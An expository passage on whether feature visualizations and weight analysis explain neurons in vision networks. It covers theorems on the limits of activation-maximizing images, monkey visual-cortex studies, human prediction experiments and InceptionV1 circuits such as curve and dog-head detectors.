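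They made ten pictures for each of ten labels and measured, in every layer, the rank correlation between the activations for these pictures and those for photographs with the same label. They rescaled the results so that 1 is the similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between two photographs with different labels. The pictures scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, so a cat picture was about as similar to cat photographs there as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third.

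Because unusual images might behave unusually in general, the researchers repeated the comparison with two collections of unfamiliar photographs, one of which contained no object from the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Even in that collection, photographs of the same kind resembled each other more than the feature visualizations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

This is good evidence against treating a class picture as a sample of how the network handles photographs. It is weaker evidence about edge and curve detectors, because the test covered only final-layer neurons in one network, using the 2017 method. A difference in the early layers is also less worrying, as Geirhos and colleagues accept, because a picture of a cat can have odd colours and repeated outlines and still show what matters for "cat". The scale is also less reliable there. In a few layers, photographs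 with the same label were barely more alike than photographs with different labels, and the researchers left those layers out.

A picture that passes the test can still mislead. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, the picture for a neuron that detects grass might show a cow on grass. The network would process it like a normal photograph, but a viewer could wrongly conclude that the neuron detects cows. VITAL would probably do well on this test because it copies the activation statistics of real images.

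### What a maximum can guarantee

The rest of the paper is a set of theorems about what a user could learn from a perfect visualization. Geirhos and colleagues give the user the exact most and least activating images and the activation for each, which is more than the usual method provides. All pixel values and activations lie between 0 and 1. The user may apply any rule to predict the activation for other images.

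One rule always works to some extent. A guess halfway between the lowest activation f_min and the highest f_max is never wrong by more than

(f_max − f_min) / 2

The main theorem is that no rule for predicting a function's output from its most and least activating images can guarantee an error smaller than half the function's range, even for a user who knows that the function is a neural network. For every rule and every neural network, another neural network has the same two images, and the rule's prediction for it is wrong by at least that much on some image.

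The proof needs only two simple functions. With a single pixel of brightness x, let

f₁(x) = max(0, 2x − 1) and f₂(x) = min(1, 2x)

The functions f₁ and f₂ are both lowest at x = 0 and highest at x = 1. A slight tilt to their flat stretches would make these points unique. A few ReLUs can compute either function. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any prediction from these extremes alone is off by at least 0.5 for one of them. The user also cannot tell whether the activation there is nearer to the maximum or the minimum.

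| What the user knows about the function | Can the user predict its values? | Can the user tell if a value is nearer the maximum or minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or that it is a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It consists of linear pieces, or never changes direction | No | No |
| It is convex (it curves only upwards) | No | No |
| It changes no faster than a known rate | No | Only if the rate is low |
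| It is linear plus a constant, with several pixels | No | No |
| It is linear plus a constant, with one pixel, or is constant | Yes | Yes |

The row for linear functions of several pixels seems to contradict the first-layer result, where the picture was the filter. The difference lies in the limit on the image. Take two neurons that each depend on two pixels:

f₁ = 0.9x₁ + 0.1(1 − x₂) and f₂ = 0.1x₁ + 0.9(1 − x₂)

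When each pixel has to lie between 0 and 1, both neurons respond most to a white first pixel and a black second one, and least to the reverse. But when both pixels are white, one neuron outputs 0.9 and the other 0.1. If the researcher instead limits the length of the image vector, as in the first-layer result, the two neurons' most activating images differ. Geirhos and colleagues note this, and add that penalties on the image could help in the same way.

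The theorems concern the worst case, so pictures are not guaranteed to be informative, but they may still be informative about most neurons that training produces. The counterexamples are simple functions that training could easily reach, though nobody knows how often it does. In experiments, people can use pictures to predict activations better than chance. This is compatible with the theorems, under which a user can be right about some neurons without knowing which ones. In a first test of the theory on 84 neurons, people found neurons somewhat easier to interpret when the gradient changed direction less during the first steps of the search (rank correlation −0.36). Straightness measured over the whole search showed no such relation.

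### Pictures as sources of hypotheses

Researchers who use feature visualization can answer that a picture only gives them a hypothesis about what a neuron does, which they test by other means, as *Feature Visualization* did with neuron 143. Geirhos and colleagues likewise recommend the method for "exploratory but not for confirmatory use cases" and advise combining it with photographs. The two sides disagree less about how to use the pictures than the title *Don't trust your eyes* suggests.

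A picture can only suggest hypotheses about what it shows, and researchers tend to design their tests around those hypotheses. Someone who thought the two-filter neuron was a vertical-edge detector might draw vertical edges of many widths and contrasts, get strong responses to all of them, and stop there. Sampling photographs from every level of activation, as Cammarata did for neuron 379, is a better check because the photographs aren't chosen based on the picture.

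### Preferred images in the visual cortex

Neuroscientists face the same gap when they look for a brain cell's preferred image. They can't access the cell's weights to calculate a gradient, so they use its firing rate to guide an image generator. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) did this in monkeys in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*. The resulting images activated the cells more than large numbers of natural images did, and the more a new image resembled them, the better the researchers could predict the cell's response to it. A maximum can be informative in practice even though the theorems don't guarantee it.

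That study used a single generator, but Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used two on the same cells. DeePSim builds an image from 4,096 numbers and tends to produce textures without whole objects. BigGAN uses 256 numbers and was trained to produce realistic photographs of single objects. The researchers showed a macaque a batch of images from both generators, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded the firing rate at one site, which could be a single cell or a small cluster. A search algorithm then made the next batch by varying the numbers behind the images that had produced the highest firing rates, separately for each generator.

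At one site in the posterior inferotemporal cortex (PIT), a later stage of the pathway for recognizing objects, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The two images evoked similar firing rates. A researcher using only BigGAN might have concluded that the site responds to birds, but both images contain a curved edge, which in the BigGAN image is the bird's neck.

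The generator also affected whether the search worked at all. The table covers 154 paired searches in two monkeys. A search counts as successful if the firing rate rose clearly above its starting level.

| Area | Successful with DeePSim (textures) | Successful with BigGAN (objects) |
|---|---|---|
| V1, the first visual area of the cortex | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4, an intermediate area | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
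| PIT | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

V1 contains Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells, so it is the closest counterpart to the early layers of an image classifier. DeePSim found a clearly better image for all ten V1 sites, while BigGAN found none. The final DeePSim images also produced higher firing rates in V4, but the two generators' final images produced about the same rates in PIT. PIT sites responded more to DeePSim's textures between about 50 and 90 milliseconds after an image appeared, and more to BigGAN's objects from about 110 milliseconds.

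A cell with two different preferred images could be responding to unrelated things, or to one small feature that both images contain. Wang and Ponce favour the shared feature. They estimated which parts of each image drove the response, and these regions matched better for two images from the same site (median correlation 0.13) than for images from different sites (0.004). The effect is real but small, so some sites may still have mixed preferences. Some recordings also combined several cells, which could create a double preference that no single cell has.

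The choice of generator had a more uniform effect in artificial networks. DeePSim produced higher activations than BigGAN in every layer that Wang and Ponce tested, including the final layer, whose neurons represent object labels. A realistic BigGAN image of what such a neuron prefers therefore does not activate it as strongly as possible. Wang and Ponce advise using several generators, so that a feature of one generator is not mistaken for a feature of the cell.

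They also measured how cells respond to images around the preferred one, which a single picture leaves out. A classic tuning curve is a graph of a cell's response as one property of the image changes. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) had treated this curve as a slice through a landscape with many dimensions. In the new study, they started from the final BigGAN image, changed it step by step along 10 to 20 independent directions, and recorded the firing rate at each step. After searches that had raised the firing rate strongly, 52% of the 342 curves with a clear effect were bell-shaped, usually peaking near the starting image, and 12% rose or fell steadily. After weaker searches, only 25% of 103 curves were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. A cell's response can therefore seem to keep increasing with some property only because the search stopped before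 reaching the peak.

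## Whether the pictures help people predict a neuron

The theorems of Geirhos and colleagues leave open how well pictures work for ordinary neurons, which researchers can test with people. Someone who has seen an explanation of a neuron should predict its response to new images better than someone who has not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as this difference:

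utility = P(correct prediction | explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

People can often guess correctly from general knowledge of photographs, so an accuracy of 67% with the pictures is unimpressive if they reach 60% without them.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) designed the task that most later studies use in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants see two photographs in the centre of a screen, one from among those that activate a neuron most and one from among those that activate it least. Nine reference images that activate the neuron strongly appear on one side, and nine that activate it very weakly appear on the other. The participant decides which central photograph goes with the strong references, and guessing gives 50% accuracy. Activation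 here means the average over the neuron's whole channel before the ReLU, so it is far below zero for the weakest images.

The references were either photographs or optimized images made with the 2017 method, and some trials had none. Borowski and colleagues meant the photographs as a simple baseline for the optimized images. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks judged 45 neurons of InceptionV1, from mixed3a to mixed5b. They were right 82% of the time with optimized images and 92% with photographs. Without references they were close to chance. With photographs they were also more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster on the trials they got right.

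A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 neurons, included a format researchers often publish, one optimized image per neuron. Accuracy was 64% with that image and 73% with a single photograph. The 13 participants with no background in the subject did about as well as the experts. In the first experiment, nine neurons that researchers had picked for their clear pictures were at most slightly easier to predict than random ones, which weakens the suspicion that published pictures are unrepresentative.

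The reference photographs had an advantage because they came from the same collection as the central photographs. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the purpose is to explain how a network handles photographs.

Optimized images also activated the neurons about ten times as strongly as the reference photographs did. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the photographs' level of activation, the optimized images had little contrast and showed hardly anything recognizable.

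### Covering part of a photograph

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested the main argument for optimization, that it isolates the causes of a neuron's activation. The researchers made two copies of a photograph that strongly activates a neuron and covered a 90 × 90 pixel square in each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the neuron more.

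Crowdworkers were right 67% of the time with optimized images as references and 60% of the time without any references. The optimized images therefore added about 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment. Three other kinds of references worked about as well as the optimized images: photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimized images, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

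Two rules that ignore the neuron came close to this score. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose covered patch had less contrast. The two lead researchers did the task themselves and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' scores.

| Task | People | Neurons | No references | Optimized images | Photographs |
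|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, in the laboratory | 10 | 45 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 | 80 | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| The same, with one reference image | 23 | 80 | not tested | 64% | 73% |
| Two photographs, online | 130 per condition | 9 | not tested | 65% | 84% |
| Covered photographs, online | 50 per condition | 18 | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The covering test may be harder when the neuron responds to textures. The square covers 16% of the photograph, so a neuron that responds to fur across the whole frame would lose little activation wherever the square is. Accuracy did tend to be higher when the two copies differed more in activation. The test's result counts against the claim that optimized images are especially good at showing what causes a neuron to activate, but it is weaker evidence that people learn almost nothing from them.

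Fel and colleagues found that MACO's pictures help people more on this task than those of the 2017 recipe. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that a vision transformer was significantly harder for participants than two older convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16.

### Larger and newer networks

InceptionV1 is small, and a larger network might have room to give each feature its own neuron. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested this in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, using the two-photograph task on 767 neurons from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

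With photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Optimized images helped less than photographs in all seven networks where the researchers tried them. They left out the two vision transformers because there was no generally accepted way to make optimized images for them. Optimized images were clearly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, but photographs were still far better.

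People were also poor judges of what they had learned from optimized images. Their confident answers were right more often than their unsure ones in almost every network when they saw photographs, but in two networks at most when they saw optimized images.

The most damaging result came when Zimmermann and colleagues changed the task slightly for two of the networks. They replaced the most extreme central photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the neuron's activation. A photograph at that percentile still activates the neuron more than 99% of others do. Accuracy with photographs as references dropped sharply, and accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance. Neurons that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the new one.

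This test would be unfair if a neuron's strongest responses formed a separate group with its own meaning. The researchers checked 15 neurons of InceptionV1 and found that each had a single peak of activations that tapered off smoothly. That makes a separate group less likely, but a neuron's meaning can still change gradually across a smooth distribution, as Oikarinen and Weng found in ResNet-50, where it changed between skiing and dogs.

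### A score without human raters

Testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 neurons in this way would take more than 200,000 answers and about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a program. It uses DreamSim, a model that rates how similar two images look to people. For a central photograph q and a set of references E, let s(q, E) be the average similarity between q and the images in E. With q⁺ and q⁻ for the strong and weak central photographs, and E⁺ and E⁻ for the strong and weak references, the chance that the program chooses correctly is

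p = σ(α × [(s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)) − (s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose the strong photograph has a similarity of 0.5 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, and the weak photograph has similarities of 0.3 and 0.4. The square bracket is then 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, and with α = 6 the probability is 86%. The Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such trials. The researchers chose α so that the scores covered about the same range as people's accuracy, using 5% of the neurons that people had already judged.

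The score's correlation with human accuracy was 0.80 for single neurons. Human accuracy is a noisy estimate from about 30 answers per neuron, which limits the correlation to about 0.82. The researchers then used the score to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested neurons in each of two networks. The 236 new participants were most accurate on the neurons that the program rated easiest and least accurate on those it rated hardest. This is good evidence that the program can stand in for people on this task.

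Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million neurons in 835 networks. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91. InceptionV1, the network behind most of the well-known pictures, had the highest average, which supports the warning that it is a favourable case. Networks that classified photographs more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

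The same pattern appeared during training. A ResNet-50's average score peaked at about 0.93 after one pass through the photographs, then declined as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes, which people find easy, and later replaces many of them with more complex ones. The untrained network already scored above chance, probably because its neurons depended heavily on colour, so a score above 50% does not prove that a neuron has learned anything.

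Other automatic measures score the example images themselves. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) proposes a measure of how clear the examples' common theme is and another of whether they contain several distinct meanings, and checks both against people's judgements.

### Early layers and later ones

Borowski and colleagues found that people shown optimized images did not do best on early neurons, although the researchers had expected this and edge and curve detectors seem easy to understand. Neurons in mixed3a, the earliest layer they tested, and mixed5b, the last layer, were slightly harder than most. Neuron 189 in mixed3a seems to distinguish horizontal stripes from vertical ones. The photographs made this surprisingly clear and the optimized images did not, though accuracy was similar, with eight of ten answers right for photographs and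 seven of ten for optimized images. Ten answers per neuron is too few to trust such a difference. The researchers suspect that the diversity term and settings not tuned to each layer made the optimized images for early layers worse.

The later studies also do not show that the pictures help more in early layers. In the covering test, neuron 430 in mixed3b was the only one on which people did clearly worse than chance. In the study of nine networks, a layer's position had little relation to accuracy, except in the two CLIP networks, where later layers were easier. Across 835 networks, the automatic score started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily, and dropped again in the last tenth. Later layers tend to have more neurons, and layers with more neurons scored higher, so depth itself may not cause these differences.

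These experiments leave out the early layers where the case that pictures explain neurons is strongest. None of them tested the first convolutional layer, because researchers can inspect its filters directly. In InceptionV1, the human studies began at mixed3a, so they did not test the line detectors and complex Gabor detectors of conv2d1 and conv2d2.

The task may also be poorly suited to early neurons. It averages a neuron's activation over the whole photograph, and two photographs with lines at the same angle may have nothing else in common. Someone comparing whole scenes could easily notice the objects and miss the lines. The results show that early neurons are no easier to predict from whole images, but they could still be easier to understand from their weights.

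### Succeeding by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object to the task because a participant can succeed by recognizing the weak photograph and choosing the other one, without any idea of what the neuron detects. Some of Borowski's participants said they had done this.

To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues replaced the strong references with photographs from the middle of each neuron's range and left the weak references in place. If people relied on the strong references, accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. The 2023 study had found ResNet-50 slightly easier, at 83% against 80% for the transformer. Measured from the new baselines, the transformer has the larger gain, about 26 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

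The correction is debatable. What suppresses a neuron is part of its behaviour, so a participant who uses the weak references has learned something real about the neuron. But relying on them is a problem for anyone who treats accuracy as a measure of how well people know what the neuron responds to. A three-point gap between networks is also too small to support a ranking when the baselines differ by more than six points.

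Colin and colleagues replaced the choice with two other tests. For each feature, participants saw a MACO picture, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active in them. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be in a new photograph or described the feature in their own words. The features came from sparse autoencoders rather than single neurons. On a scale where 50 is chance, clicks scored 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs and 71 to 80 for four newer general-purpose models of the same size class.

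DINOv2, one of the newer models, had the lowest score for clicks, but people writing descriptions reported the highest confidence for it. This is a reason to be cautious about judging pictures by how clear they seem. We cannot tell from the study how much the optimized picture contributed, because every participant also had the photographs and heatmaps. The study also covers only the final representation in each network, so it provides no evidence about edge detectors.

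### Descriptions in words

A program can also describe a neuron in words, and judging the description raises the same problem as judging a picture. According to *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), perhaps the most common test is to show people the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits them. A description that is too broad can pass this test. Suppose a neuron fires for every dog and nothing else, 1% of photographs contain dogs, and 40% contain animals. "Dog" and "animal" both fit all of the top images, but Network Dissection's overlap measure, applied to whole photographs, would give "dog" a score of 1 and "animal" 0.025.

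Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, ask people to judge descriptions against a neuron's activations across all inputs. They also developed a statistical method for combining several people's ratings, which needs only about a fifth as many ratings for the same accuracy. Researchers who work on language models often have a second model predict the activations from the description, which is the same prediction task with a model in place of the human participant.

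### One neuron at a time

Participants in the two-photograph task never have to say what a neuron detects. They may be able to choose correctly by matching colours or backgrounds, and Borowski and colleagues admit that they were often surprised when people did choose correctly. People could therefore score well on extreme photographs with a vague or mistaken idea of the feature.

The studies of single neurons also assume that each feature belongs to one neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues state this assumption in their 2023 paper and argue that it cannot be entirely wrong, since people do better than chance. They accept that a network might also represent features in combinations of neurons.

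Predicting every neuron perfectly would still not explain how the neurons work together. Suppose someone can predict the outputs of neurons A and B for any photograph. A neuron in the next layer could compute max(0, A + B) or max(0, A − B). When A and B both output 1, the first gives 2 and the second gives 0. The difference comes from the weights that connect the layers, which pictures of A and B do not show.

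## How neurons combine across layers

A neuron beyond the first layer receives the activations of earlier neurons rather than the photograph itself. Later neurons that share the same inputs can respond to very different things, depending on their weights.

### Two edge detectors, many possible neurons

Let V be the output of a vertical-edge detector and H the output of a horizontal-edge detector, and suppose for simplicity that each is either 0 or 1. Three neurons in the next layer could combine them like this:

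f_both = max(0, V + H − 1.5)

f_either = max(0, V + H − 0.5)

f_vertical = max(0, V − H)

| V | H | f_both | f_either | f_vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first neuron fires only when both edges are present, the second when at least one is, and the third when there is a vertical edge and no horizontal one. The first two differ only in their bias. Someone who has perfect pictures of V and H, and can predict their outputs for every photograph, still cannot tell which of the three neurons the network contains. On an image with both edges, the three neurons output 0.5, 1.5 and 0, so any single prediction based on V and H alone is wrong for at least two of them.

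The three neurons show only some of the possible firing patterns. The table has four rows, and a neuron can fire or stay silent in each, so there are 16 patterns in total. A single ReLU neuron with these two inputs can produce 14 of them, given the right weights and bias.

"Exactly one edge" is one of the two patterns a single neuron cannot produce. Suppose the neuron has weights p and q on the edge inputs V and H, and bias b. It stays silent on a blank patch only if b ≤ 0, and it fires for each edge alone only if p + b > 0 and q + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives p + q + b > −b ≥ 0, so the neuron also fires when both edges are present. A network needs an extra layer to produce this pattern, for example as max(0, V − H) + max(0, H − V).

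A researcher might still use knowledge of what photographs contain to guess that a neuron fed by V and H detects corners, and the guess would often be right.

### Where the edges have to be

A convolutional neuron has a separate weight for each position in its window, so different neurons can also combine the same two parts into different shapes. For example, three neurons might each have a window of 3 × 3 positions, a bias of −4, and weights of 1 at the positions in the table and 0 elsewhere. V and H output 1 wherever they detect their kind of edge.

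| Neuron | Weights on V | Weights on H | Total for an L | Total for a T | Total for a cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | Left column | Bottom row | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| T | Middle column | Top row | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Cross | Middle column | Middle row | 0 | 3 | 6 |

With the bias included, each neuron outputs 2 for its own shape and 0 for the other two if the shape is centred in the window. The pictures of V and H are the same in all three cases.

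The T neuron still responds to a cross if its window sits one row lower, so that the bar falls in the top row and two positions of the vertical edge fall in the middle column. The total is then 5 and the output is 1. A cross contains a T, so a neuron that should not respond to crosses needs a taller window, with negative weights for a vertical edge above the bar.

InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, for example, contains detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes, which all consist of curves in different arrangements.

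### A weight as a small map

The weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four indices: horizontal offset, vertical offset, input channel and output channel. For any one input channel and one output channel, the weights form a small grid the size of the filter, such as 5 × 5. The earlier neuron excites the later one when it fires at a position with a positive weight, and inhibits it when the weight is negative.

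A mixed3b neuron with a 5 × 5 filter has one map of 25 weights for each of the 256 channels of mixed3a, or 6,400 weights in all. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain why researchers rarely look at weights beyond the first layer. A weight in a hidden layer applies to another neuron's output rather than to a colour, so it means little until someone knows what that neuron responds to.

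Voss and colleagues use feature visualization to label each weight map with pictures of the two neurons it connects, and they choose the input channels with the largest weights. The pictures identify the neurons, and the maps show how the neurons combine. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a 2020 conference talk, Olah describes reverse engineering as the same two steps, first understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. An error in the first step carries over into the second.

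Some connections only make sense across several layers. To summarize them, researchers multiply the weights along every path and add the results, a quantity they call expanded weights. With i for a neuron two layers back, k for the later neuron and j for the neurons between them:

W(i → k) = Σⱼ W(i → j) × W(j → k)

In a convolutional network, the sum also runs over positions. In practice, a program computes the expanded weights as a gradient, after replacing each ReLU with a linear step. Expanded weights can show a simpler pattern than the weights of the individual layers do. Neuron 208 in mixed3b takes its strongest input from several neurons that detect black-and-white against colour. Its expanded weights one layer further back show that these inputs together make it respond to the absence of colour in the centre of the patch.

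Leaving out the ReLUs can also hide a connection completely. Suppose F_left and F_right measure the amount of fine texture on the two sides of a patch, two neurons compute max(0, F_left − F_right) and max(0, F_right − F_left), and a boundary detector adds their outputs. In the expanded weights, F_left gets +1 from the first path and −1 from the second, which add to 0, and the weights for F_right cancel in the same way. But the detector's real output is |F_left − F_right|, which depends on both. *Visualizing Weights* reports this cancellation for neuron 345 in mixed3b, a boundary detector that responds to fine texture on either side. To find such hidden connections, the paper suggests computing the gradient on particular images, or the largest gradient that any image could produce.

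### The curve circuit

The weights of the ten curve detectors in mixed3b are part of the evidence that they detect curves, and also show how the network builds them. Their main inputs are line detectors and smaller, cruder curve detectors in mixed3a. Those depend on detectors for lines and tiny curves in conv2d2, which depend on the Gabor filters of the first layers.

Olah and colleagues looked at the map of weights from one early curve detector to a full curve detector of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative weights or zeros. A small curve at any point along the large curve, in roughly the same direction, is therefore evidence for the large curve. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same line. When the two orientations are close but not equal, the positive weights are often stronger on the side where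 the small curve fits better. The pattern turns with the orientation of the later neuron.

A simplified example shows why the negative weights matter. Suppose a curve detector has weights of +1 for the matching early detector at five positions along the curve, and −1 for the opposite one at the same positions. A clean curve gives a total of 5. A patch of busy texture that makes both kinds of early detector fire at all five positions gives 5 − 5 = 0. Without the negative weights, the texture would score as high as the curve.

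If this reading of the weights is right, someone should be able to write them from scratch. Olah did this first and Cammarata extended it, using a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network by rule. The program covers hundreds of neurons over five layers, and the circuit has around 50,000 weights. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-written detectors come close to the real ones on drawn curves, but they handle varied colours and textures less well.

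This is unusually strong evidence, because most explanations of neural networks are not precise enough to run. But it does not prove that the real network computes curves in exactly this way, because different weights can produce similar outputs on a limited set of drawings. The real neurons also have many small weights that the hand-written rules leave out, and the rules' lack of tolerance for colour and texture suggests that some of these weights matter.

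### Fine texture on one side, coarse on the other

High-low frequency detectors could combine earlier neurons that already have a direction, as curve detectors do, or they could combine texture detectors that have no direction and respond to different sides of the patch. The weights are more consistent with the second explanation.

Most of the strong inputs from conv2d2 to neuron 110 in mixed3a come from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures in general and one that responds to coarse textures. Neurons in one group excite neuron 110 on the left and inhibit it on the right, and neurons in the other do the reverse. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* reports that the same two groups supply the other high-low frequency detectors, with the regions of excitation and inhibition rotated to other angles.

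The researchers checked these groups with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by a few simple patterns. With x and y for the position and i for the input channel, the weights of one detector become

W(x, y, i) ≈ S_fine(x, y) × c_fine(i) + S_coarse(x, y) × c_coarse(i)

All the detectors share the two lists c, which give the mix of conv2d2 neurons in each group. Each detector has its own two maps S, which set its orientation. A detector with a 3 × 3 map for each of the 192 conv2d2 channels has 1,728 weights, so fifteen of them have 25,920. If the formula held exactly, 654 numbers would specify all fifteen, with 384 for the two shared lists and 18 for each detector. The formula is only approximate, but it shows that much of the structure lies in a few spatial patterns.

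As a test, Schubert and colleagues drew images with a single frequency throughout and measured each group's response. The fine group responded to high frequencies and the coarse group to low ones, and the direction of the pattern had little effect on either. A detector's two maps have nearly opposite signs, so coarse texture inhibits the detector where fine texture excites it.

InceptionV1 passes the conv2d2 channels through a narrow 1 × 1 layer before the 3 × 3 filter, which could force the weights into a few patterns. The same two groups also appeared in networks without this narrow layer, so it is unlikely to be the whole explanation. One exception to this grouping is neuron 181 in conv2d2, which already detects a contrast between textures. Neuron 70 in mixed3a could have used it directly, with a stripe of positive weights down the middle of the map, but the weights between them resemble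 those of an ordinary fine-texture detector.

The weights also show why boundary detectors in mixed3b tolerate a swap of the two sides. Neuron 345 gets strong positive input from vertical high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, placed along a vertical line. Other neurons use negative weights to detect that an object continues. For example, high-low frequency detectors inhibit neuron 314, which responds to double boundaries, in places where an object should have no border.

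### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet includes over a hundred dog breeds, and InceptionV1 has many neurons that respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one group of them through four layers, from mixed3b to mixed4c. For three layers the network has two mirrored branches, one for dog heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each branch inhibits the other. The branches then feed neurons that respond to a head facing either way.

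The maps also show position. In one step, neurons that respond to a head with a neck are excited by head detectors only on the side where the head should be. In the final step, the areas of positive weight for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts meet at the same point.

A much simpler design would have been possible. A single neuron could add up eyes, fur and snouts wherever they appear, and it would fire for heads facing both ways. To compare the two designs, let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and k the strength of the inhibition between the branches:

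f = max(0, L − kR) + max(0, R − kL)

When only one kind of evidence is present, f is 1. When both are present at full strength, f is 2(1 − k). Without inhibition (k = 0), f is 2, so a jumble of dog parts would score twice as high as a real head. With k = 0.5 the two score equally, and with k = 1 the jumble scores 0, which is the "exactly one" pattern that no single ReLU neuron can produce. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has only some of this property. It also has more direct connections from parts of heads to the later detectors, which bypass both branches.

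If the two branches do separate jobs, removing one should make the network worse at recognizing animals that face one way but not the other. Olah reports that when the researchers removed the detector for right-facing heads with necks, the network misclassified animals that faced right. This experiment tests the interpretation of the weights more directly than any picture of the neurons could, because it changes one part of the circuit and checks a specific prediction. Larger deletions could be misleading, since a damaged network can fail for many reasons.

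The feature visualization for a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose has an impossible geometry. Olah and colleagues still find it informative. It shows that the neuron responds to dog heads, but not that the network processes left-facing and right-facing heads separately for three layers before combining them.

### A car from windows, body and wheels

Neuron 447 in mixed4c responds to cars. Its main inputs from mixed4b include detectors for windows (neuron 237), wheels (neuron 373), and car bodies (neuron 491). When OpenAI released Microscope, a website with pictures of every neuron in several vision models, it gave the car neuron's use of window and wheel detectors as an example of a claim that outsiders should be able to check.

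The weights for windows are positive near the top of the filter, and the weights for wheels are positive near the bottom. If each set of weights were the same at every position, an upside-down car or a pile of spare parts would activate the neuron as much as a car on the road.

At each position in the filter, the weights from all the input channels form a direction in mixed4b's activation space, and a computer can optimize an image for that direction. For the car neuron, this produces a grid of small pictures with windows in the upper part and wheels in the lower part. The grid is a feature visualization of weights instead of a neuron, and it includes some of the information that pictures of the parts leave out. *Visualizing Weights* acknowledges that if several unrelated things at one position excite the neuron, a single picture for that position cannot show them all.

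In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector.

### What a picture of the later neuron adds

Pictures of the parts do not contain the weights, but an optimized picture of the neuron they feed into depends on all the weights below it, because the optimization runs through them. This is the best reply to the argument so far, and in many cases a good one. For example, neuron 409 in mixed4b fires for photographs of dog heads. Based on the photographs alone, it could be a snout detector with a large receptive field or a detector for the kind of fur found on heads. The optimized picture has a snout, eyes and fur in a sensible overall arrangement, which counts against both alternatives and is much more informative than separate pictures of snouts, eyes and fur.

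What such a picture shows is one arrangement that produces a very high activation. It says little about which parts the neuron needs. The neurons f_both and f_either have the same best image, one with both edges, although one neuron needs both and the other needs only one. The same is true with more parts. Let windows, body and wheels each contribute 1 when present:

| Bias | Parts needed | Output for a whole car | Output when tall grass hides the wheels |
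|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Any one | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| −1.5 | Any two | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| −2.5 | All three | 0.5 | 0 |

As in the first layer, the picture does not depend on the bias, so all three versions of the neuron would produce a picture of a whole car. To tell the versions apart, a researcher has to read the bias or test the neuron on photographs with parts covered.

A neuron's best image doesn't show inhibition either. For example, the earlier edge filters f_vertical and V have the same best image, a vertical edge alone.

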